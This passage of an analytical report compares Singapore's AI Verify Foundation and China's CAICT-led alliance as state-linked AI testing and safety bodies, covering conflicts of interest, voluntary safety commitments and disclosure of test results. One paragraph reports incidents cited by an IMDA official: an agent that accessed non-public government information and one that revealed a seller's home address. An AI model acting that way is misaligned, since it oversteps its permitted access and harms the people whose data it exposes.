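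Resaro's position is more awkward because it is both an accredited tester and a premier member of the foundation. It has a vote on the committee that advises on the foundation's strategy, while the foundation decides whether to accredit Resaro and its competitors. The charter gives the committee no role in individual accreditations, and there is no public evidence that Resaro influenced its own. A rule that kept testing firms off the committee, or at least out of discussions about accreditation, would be a simple way to deal with the problem.

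The scheme's published criteria also do not require testers to be independent of their clients. A company can choose and pay its accredited tester, so the tester still has a reason to please it, as the auditors in Gujarat did. IMDA's planned subsidy would not remove this incentive if the money went to the company being tested. The foundation already introduces companies to testers, so it could also assign and pay the testers, as the reformed system in Gujarat did. For now, accreditation mainly helps buyers identify competent firms.

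### Promoting AI and judging it

IMDA's stated vision is to build a "dynamic digital economy" and a cohesive digital society. In its annual report, it put the digital economy at 18.6% of Singapore's GDP in 2024 and celebrated the growing number of companies using AI. It also writes rules on digital trust and safety. Its chairman at the time, Russell Tham, was also head of emerging technologies at Temasek, whose AI centre was a founding member of the foundation. IMDA's board included a co-founder of the online marketplace Carousell and partners in venture capital firms. Such appointments are ordinary for an agency that develops an industry but would be unusual for one that only regulated it.

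The two roles conflict less over the applications in the pilot than they would over frontier models. A bank will not keep using an assistant that invents facts about its clients, so a test that exposes the problem can help good products sell. Ng said at the October launch that the objective was to help organisations adopt AI "with greater confidence". But some profitable, popular products endanger other people. A strict judge would have to discourage their adoption, which the foundation has not yet had to do in public.

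IMDA talks openly about failures at large companies. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that Ng cited an experimental OpenAI agent that accessed non-public information in an Australian government system, and a Meta agent that gave a buyer a seller's home address. Criticising incidents that the press has already covered takes less independence than failing a member's product before its launch. IMDA's new voluntary guidelines for testing agents recommend that companies check each action an agent takes as well as whether it finishes the job. IMDA wrote them in consultation with more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

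The foundation works mostly with businesses that build on frontier models, and leaves testing the models themselves to others, including the AI Safety Institute. Singapore's system therefore offers little guidance on whether a frontier lab should release a model.

### CAICT and the Chinese alliance

CAICT has a broader role than the foundation. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes it as a key think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that is central to national standards, safety evaluations and companies' safety commitments. CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. It may therefore run a member company's industry group, help write the standards the company follows and test its models.

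In December 2024, the ministry set up its first technical committee to write and revise industrial standards for AI, with the aim of advancing the industry, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). The committee strengthened the position of the ministry, which also oversees CAICT and so can influence the promotion of AI, the standards for it and at least some of the testing.

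These links are documented, but they don't show that officials decide how a particular model scores or that the companies have no influence. Companies such as Alibaba and Huawei know far more about their own models than a ministry does, and CAICT needs their cooperation to write realistic standards, much as the European Commission needs engineers from industry. The ministry would probably prevail in a serious conflict, since it controls the institute that leads the alliance. It is not known how often companies get what they want before a disagreement becomes that serious.

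### The safety commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the alliance's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, so the alliance had brought together direct competitors. A summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists what they promised:

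- set up teams to manage safety and risk
- test models rigorously
- protect data and secure the infrastructure that models run on
- be more open about their models
- support research on safety

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the text strikingly similar to the commitments that companies from several countries made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Both include red teaming to identify severe threats and openness about what frontier models can and can't do. The Chinese companies thus accepted much of the same agenda as their foreign competitors, but through a state-led domestic body.

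The commitments are voluntary, but a company that depends on the ministry's goodwill may find them harder to refuse than Meta found the European code of practice. This is an inference from the companies' position, because none of them has publicly complained of pressure. They also had other reasons to sign, since the promises were general and a company hoping to sell abroad could use them to reassure foreign customers.

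In July 2025, seven months after the signing, DeepSeek and other large companies apparently reported how they had carried out the commitments. The alliance's commitments also came up that month at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes this as a second, slightly expanded round, with more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, and notes that DeepSeek was missing. But the new text may have been only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies would have had no reason to sign yet, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence about whether it still meant to keep its commitments.

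The companies wrote the disclosures themselves, and there is no sign that any outsider has checked them systematically, in the way that Wang and colleagues checked the American commitments to the White House. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a large expert assessment, mentions the 17 companies' commitments among recent Chinese safety measures. This shows that the commitments have attracted international notice, but not whether they have changed how any company trains or releases its models. CAICT could help to answer that by testing the signatories' models and publishing the results beside their promises.

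### CAICT's tests and who sees the results

Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, CAICT has the means to do such testing. It published the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark on WeChat in April 2024. In November 2025 it released a 58-page report on AI safety, along with a safety evaluation of models that write code.

At least some of CAICT's results are therefore public. It is unclear how much more the tested companies or the ministry see, or whether either can stop CAICT from publishing a result. These questions matter more than the number of tests. MLCommons publishes its grades by name, while INPO shows its grades only to the utilities' chief executives. Without published disclosure rules, outsiders can't know which practice CAICT follows when a result would embarrass a large Chinese company.

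Other organisations in China besides CAICT also test models. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, in its review of 2024, mentions a database of more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations and at least three government-backed institutions that had published tests or benchmarks for frontier risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia AI, published a plan for reducing these risks and the results of its own evaluations. Concordia AI also runs a platform for monitoring frontier risks and launched the second version in July 2026, according to the newsletter's home page. Having several testers makes it harder for one institute to hide a problem, if they can publish freely and have access to the same models.

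China also has compulsory checks, but they cover different risks. Under rules issued in July 2023, developers must register publicly available chatbots and image generators with the government, a process that resembles licensing and includes tests for forbidden content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. By the end of 2024 the government had registered 302 systems, 238 of them that year. The state can thus require companies to submit to tests when it considers a risk important enough, but under the alliance's commitments it relies on companies to test for severe threats voluntarily.

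### What the state provides and what it costs

Both bodies have resources that an association of companies would find hard to get on its own. IMDA supplies the foundation with an experienced director, guidelines, a link to a government safety institute and a route into international standards. CAICT gives the Chinese alliance researchers and tests that the members do not have to provide. It can also get competitors to sign the same document, whereas American labs have spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to have shared standards. Neither body appears to rely on a few frontier labs for its existence, so one lab could not easily do it serious damage by leaving.

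The drawback is that these bodies depend on the government's priorities. Chinese leaders have expressed concern about AI safety, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that their immediate priority was innovation to stimulate growth. It expected this to create tension for CnAISDA, which the government had probably backed mainly to take part in international discussions. CnAISDA is separate from the alliance, but CAICT, as an institute under the industry ministry, must face much the same choice between safety and growth. If a strict test threatened to delay a leading Chinese model, CAICT would have to weigh the model's danger against the ministry's plans for the industry.

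Political attention to safety also varies over time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI at Davos in early 2025. Yet official accounts of the main sessions at China's World Internet Conference late that year barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety, which Concordia AI took as a sign that experts, not top leaders, were driving the debate there. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference for the first time. CAICT's work on safety depends on leaders' continued interest, whereas the risk for a member-funded body is that a member leaves.

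Singapore's government has a milder version of the same conflict. It wants foreign companies to invest and local ones to adopt AI, and it makes business activity in Singapore a condition of accreditation for testers. The condition may help build a local industry, but it is unrelated to a firm's ability to test chatbots and would exclude even a highly competent foreign firm with no plans to do business there.

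Neither Singapore's AI Verify Foundation nor the Chinese alliance is known to have publicly disagreed with its government. This alone does not prove political control, since an organisation may agree with its government or settle arguments in private, and the Frontier Model Forum has not publicly quarrelled with its members either. But neither body has shown that it can decide against the state. The nearest thing to dissent in China comes from experts who raise dangers that leaders seldom mention. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that at CnAISDA's session on safety in July 2025, the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He did not criticise any policy, however, and he was speaking at a conference that China's premier had opened.
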